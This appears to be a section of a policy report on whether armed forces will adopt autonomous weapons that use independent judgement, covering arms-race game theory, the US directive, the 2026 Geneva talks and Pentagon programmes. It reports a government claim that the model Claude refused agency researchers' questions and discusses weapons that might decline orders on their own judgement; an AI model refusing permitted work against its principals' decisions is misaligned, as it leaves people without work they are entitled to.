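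### Steps too small to notice

In *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers* (2012), the American law professors Anderson and Waxman call autonomous weapons inevitable. They argue that better sensors and computers will make these weapons possible, and that faster warfare and political pressure to protect soldiers and civilians will create demand for them. They expect the change to come gradually, so that nobody faces a clear decision to adopt autonomy.

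Anderson and Waxman imagine small armed robots scouting ahead of peacekeepers in a town with snipers. An early model looks for signs of enemy weapons and alerts an operator, who decides whether to fire. The next model fires unless the operator vetoes the shot. *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a later version of their argument, adds a model that fires by itself but requests permission if it predicts too much harm to civilians. Engineers may eventually remove the link to the operator because an enemy could jam or hack it.

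Small increases in autonomy can add up to a large one. Suppose a weapon fires 1% of its shots without a person's approval, and each new model increases that share by half. No model seems very different from the last, but the tenth new model fires 58% of its shots without approval. A review board that compared each model only with its predecessor could easily approve all ten.

The board could prevent this by comparing every model with the same fixed standard. The American directive on autonomous weapons does roughly that, because its test is whether a weapon selects and engages targets by itself. The 2012 version required two undersecretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to approve any exception to its limits. In 2018, Heins found no public record of a system that had received this approval.

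But a force can cross even a fixed line by changing a setting. A drone with terminal guidance might search nearby for a few seconds if it loses sight of its target. Engineers can turn it into an area-search weapon by changing one number in its software so that it searches for ten minutes.

A force could also move gradually towards weapons that use their own judgement. It might first let a drone that has lost contact with its operators abort if its target has gone, and eventually let it look for a better target. But a force that tests its weapons carefully would probably notice the change once its officers began to disagree about what the drone should do.

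Anderson and Waxman predict little independent judgement. They write that a robot without a link could either carry out its own programming or become genuinely autonomous, meaning that it could generate actions that suit a changing environment. These are close to the two designs compared here, and the argument about small steps supports neither over the other. Anderson and Waxman expect genuine autonomy to "remain rare for the foreseeable future". They also expect responsible countries to give their early autonomous weapons hard rules, such as never firing if a person is within a certain distance of the target.

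They think attitudes will change. People who trust driverless cars may come to expect the same technology in weapons, and may even object if an army refuses to use it. The comparison is imperfect because an enemy will look for ways to make a weapon fail, while other drivers are not trying to make a driverless car crash.

### Rulers who distrust their soldiers

Horowitz, the political scientist who worked with Scharre on defining these weapons, has argued that autocrats have a particular reason to want autonomous weapons, which would let them rely on fewer people. They cannot be sure that their soldiers will fire on a crowd or that their officers will not join a coup.

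Commenters raised the same worry on the Effective Altruism Forum, under a post by Kyle Bogosian, who had served in an artillery unit and argued against campaigning for a ban. One wrote that a government with autonomous weapons might no longer need its people's consent and could easily crush dissent. Another imagined an American president who lost an election and refused to leave. Soldiers and bodyguards would escort him out, the commenter wrote, but armed machines would obey whoever held their codes.

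This is a good reason for an autocrat to replace soldiers with machines, but a poor one for giving the machines independent judgement. The autocrat is afraid that a lieutenant will use his judgement and refuse to shoot protesters, and a machine that could decide whether an attack made sense might also refuse. Bogosian, answering one of these comments, expected machines able to lead large formations to have general intelligence, and thought people could "expect and demand that they have a decent moral compass", which would not reassure an autocrat.

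For an autocrat facing protesters, remote control would be better than weapons that use their own judgement. If one loyal operator can handle 20 machines, 50 operators can control 1,000, and protesters are unlikely to be able to jam the links. Fixed rules would also serve him well, because someone he trusts could check them. The argument for autonomy is more convincing for a war against a foreign army that can jam. An autocrat who has promoted officers for loyalty rather than skill might also trust software more than those officers to take the initiative.

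### Rivals who delegate more

In March 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said at a public event that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to machines, except where events moved faster than people could react. He added that the country might face a competitor more willing to delegate, and would then have to decide how best to compete.

Horowitz has described how a country that fears its rival will fight at machine speed may field weapons before testing them properly, which gives the rival a reason to hurry too. In *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, a study commissioned by the US Air Force, Morgan, Boudreaux and colleagues (2020) ask whether potential enemies would accept limits like America's and, if not, whether American restraint would become a disadvantage in war.

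Heins goes further than Work and writes that autonomous weapons "seem inevitable". An enemy at a disadvantage will be tempted to automate killing, he argues, and the United States would then have "no choice" but to do the same or risk losing. He compares autonomous weapons to the machine gun. In 1893 a colonial police force of about 300 used five machine guns to defeat thousands of Matabele fighters in what is now Zimbabwe, yet European generals were slow to learn from such battles before the First World War. The comparison is a fair warning against adopting a weapon too late, but it has little bearing on whether armed forces would delegate judgement to weapons, since machine gunners chose their own targets.

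Heins nevertheless wants the United States to support a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. He recommends starting with defensive ones, which he thinks voters and leaders will accept more easily. He also shows how weak the distinction between offensive and defensive weapons could be. With "minimal reprogramming", he writes, a swarm built to protect an aircraft carrier could disrupt flights from an enemy carrier instead.

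A rival's new weapon gives a country a reason to counter it, but the counter need not have the same design, which leaves a gap in the race argument. A ship under attack by 1,000 drones needs to detect and destroy them quickly, whether they follow fixed rules or use judgement. Anderson and Waxman expect someone to build and sell a crude weapon that shoots at anything firing a gun, without regard for civilians. They think this would increase demand for faster defences, some of them more autonomous, but such defences could still follow fixed rules.

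### Three games

Game theory helps to show when a race would force both sides to adopt a weapon. Suppose two rival states each choose either to adopt weapons that use independent judgement or to refrain. The table gives the value of each outcome to one of the states, with higher numbers better. The rival faces the same choice with the same numbers.

| Game | Both restrain | This state alone adopts | The rival alone adopts | Both adopt |
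|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting alone pays | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| An unreliable weapon also hurts its owner | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| The weapon hurts its owner even against a rival that has adopted | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

If a state gains by being the only one to adopt autonomy, it does better by adopting it whether or not its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival adopts. Both therefore adopt and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 each would get if both held back. People who call autonomy inevitable usually have this game, the prisoner's dilemma, in mind.

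If an unreliable weapon also hurts its owner, for instance by attacking friendly troops, a state's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Restraint is better if the rival also shows restraint (4 rather than 3), but adopting the weapon is better if the rival adopts it (2 rather than 1). With these numbers, a state does better to show restraint if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. If showing restraint alone would lead to a crushing defeat, worth −5 instead of 1, the state would have to be more than 87.5% sure. States can therefore avoid a race in this game only if they can reassure each other that they will show restraint.

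If the weapon leaves a state worse off even against a rival that has adopted it, the state is better off not adopting it whatever the rival does, and can let the rival make that mistake.

The games differ in whether the advantage of adopting is greater than the harm an unreliable weapon does to its own side. Suppose adopting is worth 1 unit against a rival that restrains and 3 against a rival that has adopted, where it may prevent a defeat. If the weapon does its owner 4 units of harm, the state should restrain in both cases. If it does 2, the state should restrain only as long as its rival does. If it does 0.5, the state should adopt in both cases. As weapons become more reliable, the same two states could go from a game in which neither should adopt to one in which both will, so the race argument could become correct in ten years even if it is wrong now.

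Even when a state would gain by adopting autonomous weapons alone, restraint can last if two states face the same choice every year and can find out what the other has done. Suppose each state values next year's result at 90% of this year's, and would adopt the weapons permanently if it discovered that its rival had them. Mutual restraint is worth 3 a year to each state. A state that secretly adopts the weapons gets 4 a year until its rival finds out, and 2 a year after that. It then gains by cheating only if it keeps the secret for at least seven years. If the states value next year's result at only 70% of this year's, two years of secrecy are enough.

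Independent judgement is easy to hide. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a drone that uses its own judgement may look exactly like one that doesn't, and an army could install the software just before a war. The crisis leading up to the war would also make leaders care less about the future.

The games also leave out the option of countering a rival's new weapon with a different design. If a defence that followed fixed rules gave a state a payoff of 2.5 against a rival that had adopted, that would be better than copying the rival, which gives 2. The rival would also gain less from adopting.

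Which game applies depends on the weapon. Automatic fire has long been worth adopting for missile defence on ships, whatever the enemy does, but the weapons that navies adopted follow fixed rules. In 2003 American commanders treated Patriot's automatic fire as doing their own side more harm than good, at least against an enemy with few missiles left. Weapons that make mission decisions probably also belong in one of the games where unreliability hurts the owner, because their error rate in unforeseen situations is still unknown.

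### Weapons that forces gave up or locked

The United States has given up a working autonomous weapon at least twice, which armed forces would rarely do if competition always forced them to adopt autonomy. Its reasons are less clear. It may have wanted to keep control or save money, or its plans for war may have changed.

The US Navy withdrew its anti-ship Tomahawk in the 1990s without having fired it in combat. The missile could fly for about half an hour. In that time a ship moving at 30 knots could reach any point in an area of roughly 2,400 square kilometres, so a captain couldn't be sure that the missile would find the intended warship before it found something else. Scharre's *Army of None* attributes the Navy's unease partly to this uncertainty. But the Soviet fleet that the missile was meant to sink was also no longer much of a threat, and the Navy could convert its stock into land-attack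 missiles, which it was using heavily.

The Navy's later purchases suggest that the lack of an enemy mattered a great deal. As China's fleet grew, the Navy bought the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, which can also find and choose its target. That missile is much better at recognising a particular ship, so the Navy may also have been satisfied that it could control the weapon.

The evidence that control was the reason for cancellation is stronger for LOCAAS, the small weapon that searched for missile launchers, because CNAS reports that Pentagon leaders feared it would hit the wrong thing. A high price is an unlikely explanation, since the name stood for Low Cost Autonomous Attack System, although officials do sometimes cancel a cheap weapon to pay for something else. But the Pentagon was under little competitive pressure, because no enemy had a similar weapon that threatened American forces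 at the time. The case therefore shows that a dominant power can hold back when doing so puts it at little disadvantage.

The Super aEgis II, a South Korean gun turret, is the clearest example of buyers choosing human control. An engineer at its manufacturer, DoDAAM, told the BBC in 2015 that the original version could fire by itself, but all its customers had asked for safeguards because they feared it would make a mistake. An operator now has to enter a password before the gun can fire. Neither cost nor doctrine explains this well, because the customers asked for an extra feature on a weapon they were going to buy anyway.

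Still, the buyers gave up very little. The turret guards fixed places such as air bases, where a cable can connect it to an operator, so requiring a human decision does not prevent it from firing, as it would with a jammed drone. The restraint is also easy to reverse, because an engineer can remove the password.

South Korea has shown similar restraint on its border with the North. Anderson and Waxman reported in 2012 that it had limited its sentry robot there to alerting operators, who decided whether to fire. In 2018, Heins wrote that South Korea's border guns could reportedly kill without a person's approval but did not seem to operate regularly in that mode. South Korea thus kept the capability for an emergency but did not normally use it, despite having a dangerous neighbour.

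Attempts to ban other weapons have a mixed record. Anderson and Waxman point out that legal bans on military submarines and aircraft gave way to rules for their use, while the ban on poison gas largely survived. US Defense Department lawyers rejected blinding lasers in the 1990s. One explanation comes from Bogosian, who calls the research on arms control mixed but thinks arms control works only for weapons that are not vital to a country's security.

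If he is right, restraint should be hardest to maintain for weapons that can find hidden or moving targets after losing their link, because few other weapons can do that. It should be easier for weapons that make mission decisions, because their advantage over a good fixed rule is smaller and less certain.

### The Geneva talks of November 2026

If each state will hold back only when its rival does, a treaty could reassure both. The obvious forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members have to agree unanimously. In December 2021 they failed to approve treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons because Russia, the United States and others objected, according to News' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021). They only let a group of experts continue its work, with no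 concrete goal.

They met again in Geneva from 16 November 2026. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) reports that by then the experts had agreed on elements of a possible text, but not on whether it should be legally binding. After negotiating through the final night, the conference gave the experts two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the possibility of a binding instrument was "still open", according to A News. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate one immediately.

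The states' positions, mostly as The Guardian described them in accounts that Antena 3 and other outlets relayed, were as follows.

| Position | States |
|---|---|
| Proposed starting treaty negotiations now | Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama |
| Supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one | Many others, including Ukraine, China and Iran |
| Preferred an agreement that was not binding | South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France, Germany |
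| Avoided committing to a binding treaty but looked for wording that everyone could accept | United States |
| Opposed the mandate and delayed the talks | Russia |

Russia opposed the treaty most actively. Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* reports that Russia's objection to observers on the first day, including the European Union, forced delegates into informal sessions, and that Russia later demanded changes to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons. Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had not acted in good faith but that the American delegates had looked for a compromise.

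The United States was still far from supporting a treaty. It proposed that any negotiations take five years, whereas the Red Cross and campaigners wanted them to take one year. In late September, RBC-Ukraine reported that American and Russian delegates had removed a draft's requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Israel also opposed binding commitments.

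Other countries have changed their positions. In 2021 Germany's new government sought a binding international ban, but by 2026 Germany was among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement. China called for a ban in 2016, but Heins reports that by 2018 it was advocating "responsible use" instead. At the Geneva conference China was again open to a new protocol, though Russia's opposition made one unlikely.

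Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that Russia and the United States want more freedom to develop autonomous weapons. Their position is weaker evidence that such weapons are inevitable than it seems. A state that wanted these weapons would oppose a treaty, but so might one that would prefer nobody had them but doubted that inspectors could detect violations. Wanting the freedom to develop them also doesn't tell us what the two countries will build, since countries often keep options open that they never use.

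The talks also cover weapons that do not use judgement, such as the Harpy, because these count as autonomous too. The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. Such a ban would affect weapons that use independent judgement more than those that follow fixed rules, but it would also cover a simple automatic gun that targets people.

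States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions. They would have enough support, since 163 states backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee in October calling for negotiations on an instrument. But diplomats warned in 2021 that a ban would achieve little if the countries developing the weapons stayed out. Such a treaty could still make buyers and suppliers more reluctant, though it would not assure the United States or Russia that the other was holding back.

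### What would refute the prediction

A prediction that armed forces will eventually build something cannot be proved wrong unless it has a date. Adams published his in 2001, and 25 years later its supporters can still say that the time has not come. They should therefore state which weapon they expect, who will field it and by when. For example, they could predict that by 2036 at least one major military power will have fielded large numbers of weapons that can decide, after losing contact with their operators, whether an attack still makes sense.

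If nobody has such weapons by then because they still make too many mistakes, Adams and Heins could say that they were wrong only about the date. The evidence against their prediction would be much stronger if tests showed that the software was reliable and cheap, and an army losing many of its drones to jamming in a major war still chose fixed rules or better communication links. Reliable, cheap software and heavy losses to jamming were supposed to force commanders to adopt independent judgement.

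Evidence could also count against the race mechanism itself. If one country fielded weapons with independent judgement and its rivals responded with jammers, decoys and faster fixed-rule defences instead of copying it, that would suggest that competition does not force states to match each other's designs. So would a country withdrawing such a weapon after a wartime accident and not bringing it back, although its enemy continued to use one. The Tomahawk and LOCAAS do not settle this, because the United States gave them up when it faced no equal rival.

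A signed treaty would be weak evidence against the prediction unless inspectors could check the software or countries gave up weapons they already had. More drones that choose their own targets would confirm the weak version of the prediction but not the strong one. The Russian drone that apparently picked out propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia and the April 2026 American doctrine that envisages AI initiating actions both support only the weak version, since neither requires a weapon to reconsider its mission.

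Secrecy makes this difficult to observe. Investigators who recover a wrecked drone can see whether it had an antenna, but they may not be able to tell whether its software followed a list of rules or weighed the purpose of the attack. The best public evidence would probably be a drone that broke off an attack for a reason its makers had not written down, followed by an official explanation of why, which armed forces have little reason to publish.

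## What governments have decided and bought

Outsiders can seldom inspect a weapon's software, but they can read some of the rules governments write for weapons and track some of what governments buy. Purchases are better evidence of what armed forces want than rules or announcements, because a government can permit or announce a weapon while spending little or nothing on it. Most of the evidence here is American because the United States publishes more of its policy than most military powers.

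### The American directive

Since 2012 the US Department of Defense has required that weapons with autonomous functions let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that "appropriate" still has no clear definition. An officer who sets a search area and a target description before launch has exercised some judgment, and officials could decide that this is enough for a weapon that hunts warships far out at sea.

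Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, told reporters in 2023 that the directive bans no particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense. But it requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before troops receive them, which makes these weapons harder to buy. The officials check, for example, that the weapon operates only within the time and area its commander intended.

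Before the weapon is fielded, testers must also show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This is easier with a short list of rules than with learned software, where fixing one fault can cause another.

The reviews also limit the gradual drift that Anderson and Waxman expect, because a weapon needs a new review if its software, targets, mission or surroundings differ substantially from what the officials approved.

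The 2012 text exempted supervised weapons from the review if they defended bases or crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks and did not choose people as targets. The 2023 text extends the exemption to defences stationed away from the base they protect, and to weapons that guard uncrewed vehicles and vessels. All of these weapons choose targets within narrow limits.

The directive does not apply to mines, so a weapon that waits on the sea floor for a submarine may fall outside it. It also does not cover laboratory work or field experiments. Breaking Defense reported in 2023 that even the most advanced American programmes, including the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, were still at that stage.

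The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need. Under the 2012 text, the legal review could not be waived. The 2023 waiver clause does not make this exception, though another paragraph still requires legal reviews in general. AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* reproduces a legislative provision that would require the defense secretary to give notice of waivers.

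Human Rights Watch considers the 2023 directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. Some officers have thought American policy stricter than it is. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on requirements for defences against drones, said that policy required a person to authorise the engagement at some point. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* corrects him. Officers who share his belief will not ask for weapons that the policy would allow, so some American restraint may come from misreading the policy and be weak evidence of how much control commanders want.

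### What the directive requires when the link fails

The 2012 version of the Department of Defense text required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to make sure that, if communications failed, the weapon would not select and engage targets that an authorised person had not already selected. This was not a complete ban, because designers could still ask the senior officials to approve a weapon that would do this.

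The 2023 version drops that sentence but reaches nearly the same result. It requires senior review for a weapon with an autonomous mode, even if the weapon also has a semi-autonomous one. A drone that follows its operator's commands while the link works and picks its own targets if the link fails has an autonomous mode.

| What the drone does after losing its link | Does it need senior review? |
|---|---|
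| Returns or destroys itself | No |
| Strikes coordinates that its operator entered | No |
| Searches only for the column its operator chose | No |
| Searches for any vehicle of a certain type | Yes |
| May attack only the chosen column, but decides for itself whether to abort | Apparently not |
| Looks for a new target that would serve the commander better | Yes |

The drone that decides for itself whether to abort would apparently not need senior review, because it would count as semi-autonomous. An official who wanted to try independent judgement would therefore face the fewest obstacles with a drone that can use it only to hold fire. That drone would still have to pass the ordinary tests. The directive also calls for technology that the relevant staff can audit and explain, which would be difficult if the drone runs a language model.

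Under the Pentagon's directive, a weapon that cannot finish its attack as intended should by default stop or ask an operator. A jammed drone cannot reach its operator, so it can only stop. But according to the directive's glossary, reducing failures to an acceptable level does not mean "never engaging targets". The Pentagon therefore accepts some risk of a wrong strike in return for a useful weapon, the same trade-off used in the break-even calculation for judgement. The directive gives no figure for acceptable risk.

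### The doctrine of April 2026

The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, adding a chapter on the future. In it, the Pentagon warns that the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. Bloomberg called the document the most explicit sign so far that the Pentagon is interested in removing people from life-and-death decisions.

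The sentence is still weak evidence for independent judgement. It describes something that may become necessary, and "completely autonomous" could equally mean a weapon like the Harpy or one that reconsiders its mission. The first reason it gives is speed, but a weapon following a fixed rule can often react fast enough. The rest of the document is more cautious. It warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and it holds commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks whatever tool they use. It calls for clear ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI but does not supply them.

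Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official said that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". The official was describing the present and the chapter is about the future, so the statement does not contradict the doctrine. However, it is accurate only if "AI technologies" excludes the software in weapons already in service, such as the Phalanx and the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile.

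On the day of Bloomberg's report, the Pentagon also announced a network of AI agents that would give commanders information faster while people kept making the targeting decisions. The directive applies only to weapons, so it would probably not cover these agents. CSIS's proposal to treat targeting software as a weapon in its own right would bring some of them under the directive.

### The June memorandum and the missing update

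On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm, thought the order could signal a major change in policy. It put the directive at the centre of the debate on military AI, though NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* calls it a relatively obscure document.

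No new text seems to have become public by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued the update without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. The memorandum called for a classified annex, so part of the policy may stay secret even if the update is published. The 2023 directive remains the best public guide to the American rules.

The memorandum gives some idea of what the update should contain. The White House wants military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as people being able to monitor a system's operation and results and correct it when needed. Nobody can monitor or correct a drone that has lost its link, so on a strict reading a drone would fail the requirement as soon as the enemy jammed it, unless limits that people set before launch count as control.

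The White House also wants AI to be "robust", meaning that it keeps performing in varied circumstances, including ones its designers did not intend. Fixed rules are weakest in those unintended circumstances, so a strict test of robustness might favour weapons that use judgement, at least if the judgement was good, even though pre-programmed responses would do better on a strict test of control.

### The Senate committee's rules

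The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its own rules on 10 June, in its draft of the annual defence bill. The Arms Control Association says they largely endorse autonomous weapons, and the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. But the rules would also write the directive's review process into law and spell out what human judgment requires. People would have to be able to supervise a weapon and intervene or end its attack, and the weapon would need fail-safes that let them take manual control.

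These rules would be easy to apply to a Phalanx because its crew is nearby. For a jammed drone, their effect depends on whether the operator must be able to intervene at all times or only while the link works. Requiring it at all times would rule out nearly every area search beyond radio range, while requiring it only while the link works would change very little.

Weapons would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. A weapon that follows a fixed rule could meet this requirement far more easily than one that relies on a neural network. A drone that destroys itself in the attack would have to send its record first, which jamming may prevent.

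The committee also wants a central register of failures and near misses. Such a register might have drawn attention to Patriot's near misses before 2003. However, a proposed cut would remove two-thirds of the budget of the testing office that would have to check whether weapons work against adaptive enemies. The rules were still a draft when the committee approved them, and the final bill may not include them.

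### Replicator

The Pentagon has so far put more weight on how many systems it buys than on their capacity for judgement. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary who had approved that year's directive, announced Replicator, a programme to field several thousand cheap uncrewed systems within two years. The Pentagon planned to spend about $500 million a year on it for the first two years. According to later press reports, hundreds had been delivered by the deadline.

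The first weapon the Pentagon named for Replicator was the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition with terminal guidance. Its operator picks the target on a video screen and can call off the dive. Through Replicator, the Pentagon also paid for software to keep drones connected under jamming and software to let large groups of them coordinate. Paying for better links suggests that it wanted to keep people in contact with the drones where it could. Coordination software can divide up tasks that people have set or make targeting decisions, depending on how a force uses it.

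### The Autonomous Warfare Command

In July 2026, Hegseth ordered a new office to oversee the Pentagon's uncrewed systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, to be led by a four-star officer. A team called Project Agincourt is preparing for it (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Hegseth said Ukraine showed that forces need a system built to adapt, and that no single type of drone wins wars.

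The published plans for the Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command are mostly about buying and organising, although its name suggests weapons that decide for themselves. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, quotes the command's approved mission, which is to build and sustain "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and win "the cost exchange", meaning to destroy expensive enemy equipment with cheap drones. Drones can do this with terminal guidance or by striking fixed coordinates, and the mission does not require weapons that can reconsider their orders.

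The project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, want the Pentagon to base its purchases on results. In an October letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, they wrote that competitions, exercises and combat would determine which systems they expand and which they cut. This works well for finding out which drones hit their targets, but it is likely to miss rare mistakes. If a drone strikes wrongly once in 1,000 flights, an exercise with 50 flights has only about a 5% chance of revealing the problem. Such contests could therefore favour a weapon with ambitious software over a more limited one that fails less often.

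In early December the command was still a concept, according to National Law Review, but the office preparing it was already advising on investment and coordinating the services' programmes. The November memo set a deadline of 7 January 2027 for sending the president a nominee to lead the command, which should begin operating by 1 October 2027. The Senate committee had proposed a similar command in its bill, but Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests that support in Congress is weak. West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress does not act, the defense secretary could delegate the powers he already has.

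The Army's plans are more specific. On 1 October its acting secretary ordered it to speed up work to field autonomous combat vehicles, supply boats, reconnaissance systems and "autonomous fires", among other things, by the 2028 fiscal year. A supply boat can steer itself without choosing whom to attack. "Autonomous fires" could mean an uncrewed launcher that shoots at coordinates people send it, a weapon that finds its own targets, or something in between.

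### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, one of its AI suppliers, shows which limits the department refused to accept. The Pentagon began using Anthropic's model Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. According to the company's court petition, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the department insisted that September on being allowed "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

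In March 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws, which barred contractors from using its products in their work for the department. Courts have since issued conflicting rulings on the decision.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| March | The Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws |
| August | A federal court in California strikes down one designation as retaliation for the company's public statements |
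| 25 September | A federal appeals court in Washington upholds the other, by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the appeals court to reconsider |

Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) treated the September ruling as a victory for Trump and the Pentagon. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the D.C. Circuit and the California court applied different laws. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by an adversary, while the law in the D.C. Circuit case covers "any person" and does not require hostile intent. When Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reviewed the case in mid-November, Anthropic's challenge was still pending and contractors who used its models still faced legal risk.

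The Pentagon may have rejected the restriction simply to keep its options open, so the dispute does not prove that it was building a fully autonomous weapon with Claude. The June memorandum has since made it general policy to keep such options open, by requiring that no company be able to stop the government from using an AI system its forces depend on.

In court, the government presented evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and it worried that lives could be lost if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The appeals court found this worry reasonable, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). A department that regards a refusal as a security risk is unlikely to want weapons that may decline an attack based on their own judgement.

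An armed force might still want a drone that turns back because the bridge has collapsed, since that drone would be serving its commander's purpose and not its manufacturer's policy. But an officer at headquarters who cannot see the bridge does not know whether the drone turned back because it understood his intent or because it refused his order.

### Britain, China, Russia and Israel

Other governments define autonomous weapons so differently that their promises are hard to compare. British military doctrine of 2017 used the word "autonomous" only for a machine that understands "higher-level intent" and can choose among courses of action without depending on human oversight. Britain said it had no such weapons and did not intend to develop any. In this report's terms, Britain renounced weapons that make mission decisions but said little about weapons like the Harpy. A House of Lords committee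 complained in 2018 that the definition did not match those of other governments.

In 2022 the British defence ministry moved closer to the American approach. It asked for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, which leaves room for weapons to choose targets within limits. Its most prominent recent purchase is a "digital targeting web" that connects sensors, commanders and weapons to help people choose targets faster, part of a package of more than £1 billion announced in 2025. British policy may be loosening further, though the evidence is thin. One line in 72news.ru's *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей* mentions a Financial Times report that Britain might allow AI to choose targets in war.

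China's official definition is narrower still. In a 2018 position paper, China listed five features of the weapons it was concerned about, including that nobody can stop them once they have started and that they can learn by themselves to go beyond what people expect. Hardly any commander would order such a weapon. The Harpy, which China bought from Israel in the 1990s, chooses its own targets but does not learn, so China can support a ban in these terms and still buy weapons like it.

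Chinese military writers also have doubts about control. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese-language articles on AI and warfare and found experts worried about poor data, inadequate testing and systems that commanders could not trust. The army's press has complained for years about the "five incapables", a slogan for officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises.

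The slogan can support either design. Leaders who doubt their officers might prefer a machine's judgement to a poor commander's. But an army that has trouble getting its officers to understand intent would also struggle to state it clearly enough for a machine. The Communist Party, which insists on its command of the army, also has the autocrat's reason to prefer weapons that do exactly what it ordered.

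Russia's official definition of autonomous weapons covers fully autonomous uncrewed systems but excludes munitions. This could exempt drones that destroy themselves when they attack, the kind of weapon for which Russia most needs autonomy. Russia also holds that each state should decide for itself how people control its weapons. If investigators are right that the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 chose its own target, Russia's practice is consistent with this permissive position.

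Israel has the longest record of selling weapons that choose their own targets, and has exported one of them, the Harpy, to several countries. It has also used software to recommend targets in Gaza, with officers approving the attacks. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers sometimes spent only about 20 seconds on a recommendation from one of these systems. The Israeli military disputed the account and said its analysts checked each target independently. If the report is right, officers formally made the decisions in those cases but relied mostly on the software.

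### Announced, funded and fielded

Sorting these items by progress gives a different picture from the announcements alone. The last column shows the most control each is known to give the machine.

| Item | How far it had got by late 2026 | What it hands over |
|---|---|---|
| Switchblade 600 (United States) | Fielded | Terminal guidance |
| Phalanx and Aegis in automatic settings (United States) | Fielded | Target decisions within limits |
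| Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (United States) | Fielded | Target decisions within limits |
| Harpy (Israel, China and others) | Fielded | Target decisions within limits |
| Drones without antennas (Russia) | Used in combat, apparently as an experiment | Target decisions within limits |
| Digital targeting web (Britain) | Funded | Neither decision; it advises people |
| "Autonomous fires" (US Army) | Ordered for the 2028 fiscal year | Unclear |
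| Autonomous Warfare Command (United States) | Announced | Nothing by itself |
| "Completely autonomous systems" (United States) | Mentioned in doctrine as a possible need | At least target decisions |

No government is known to have paid for a weapon that makes mission decisions. Secret programmes could exist, since such judgement is easy to hide in software. But weapons that make target decisions could be hidden the same way, and governments have advertised, exported and used them for decades.
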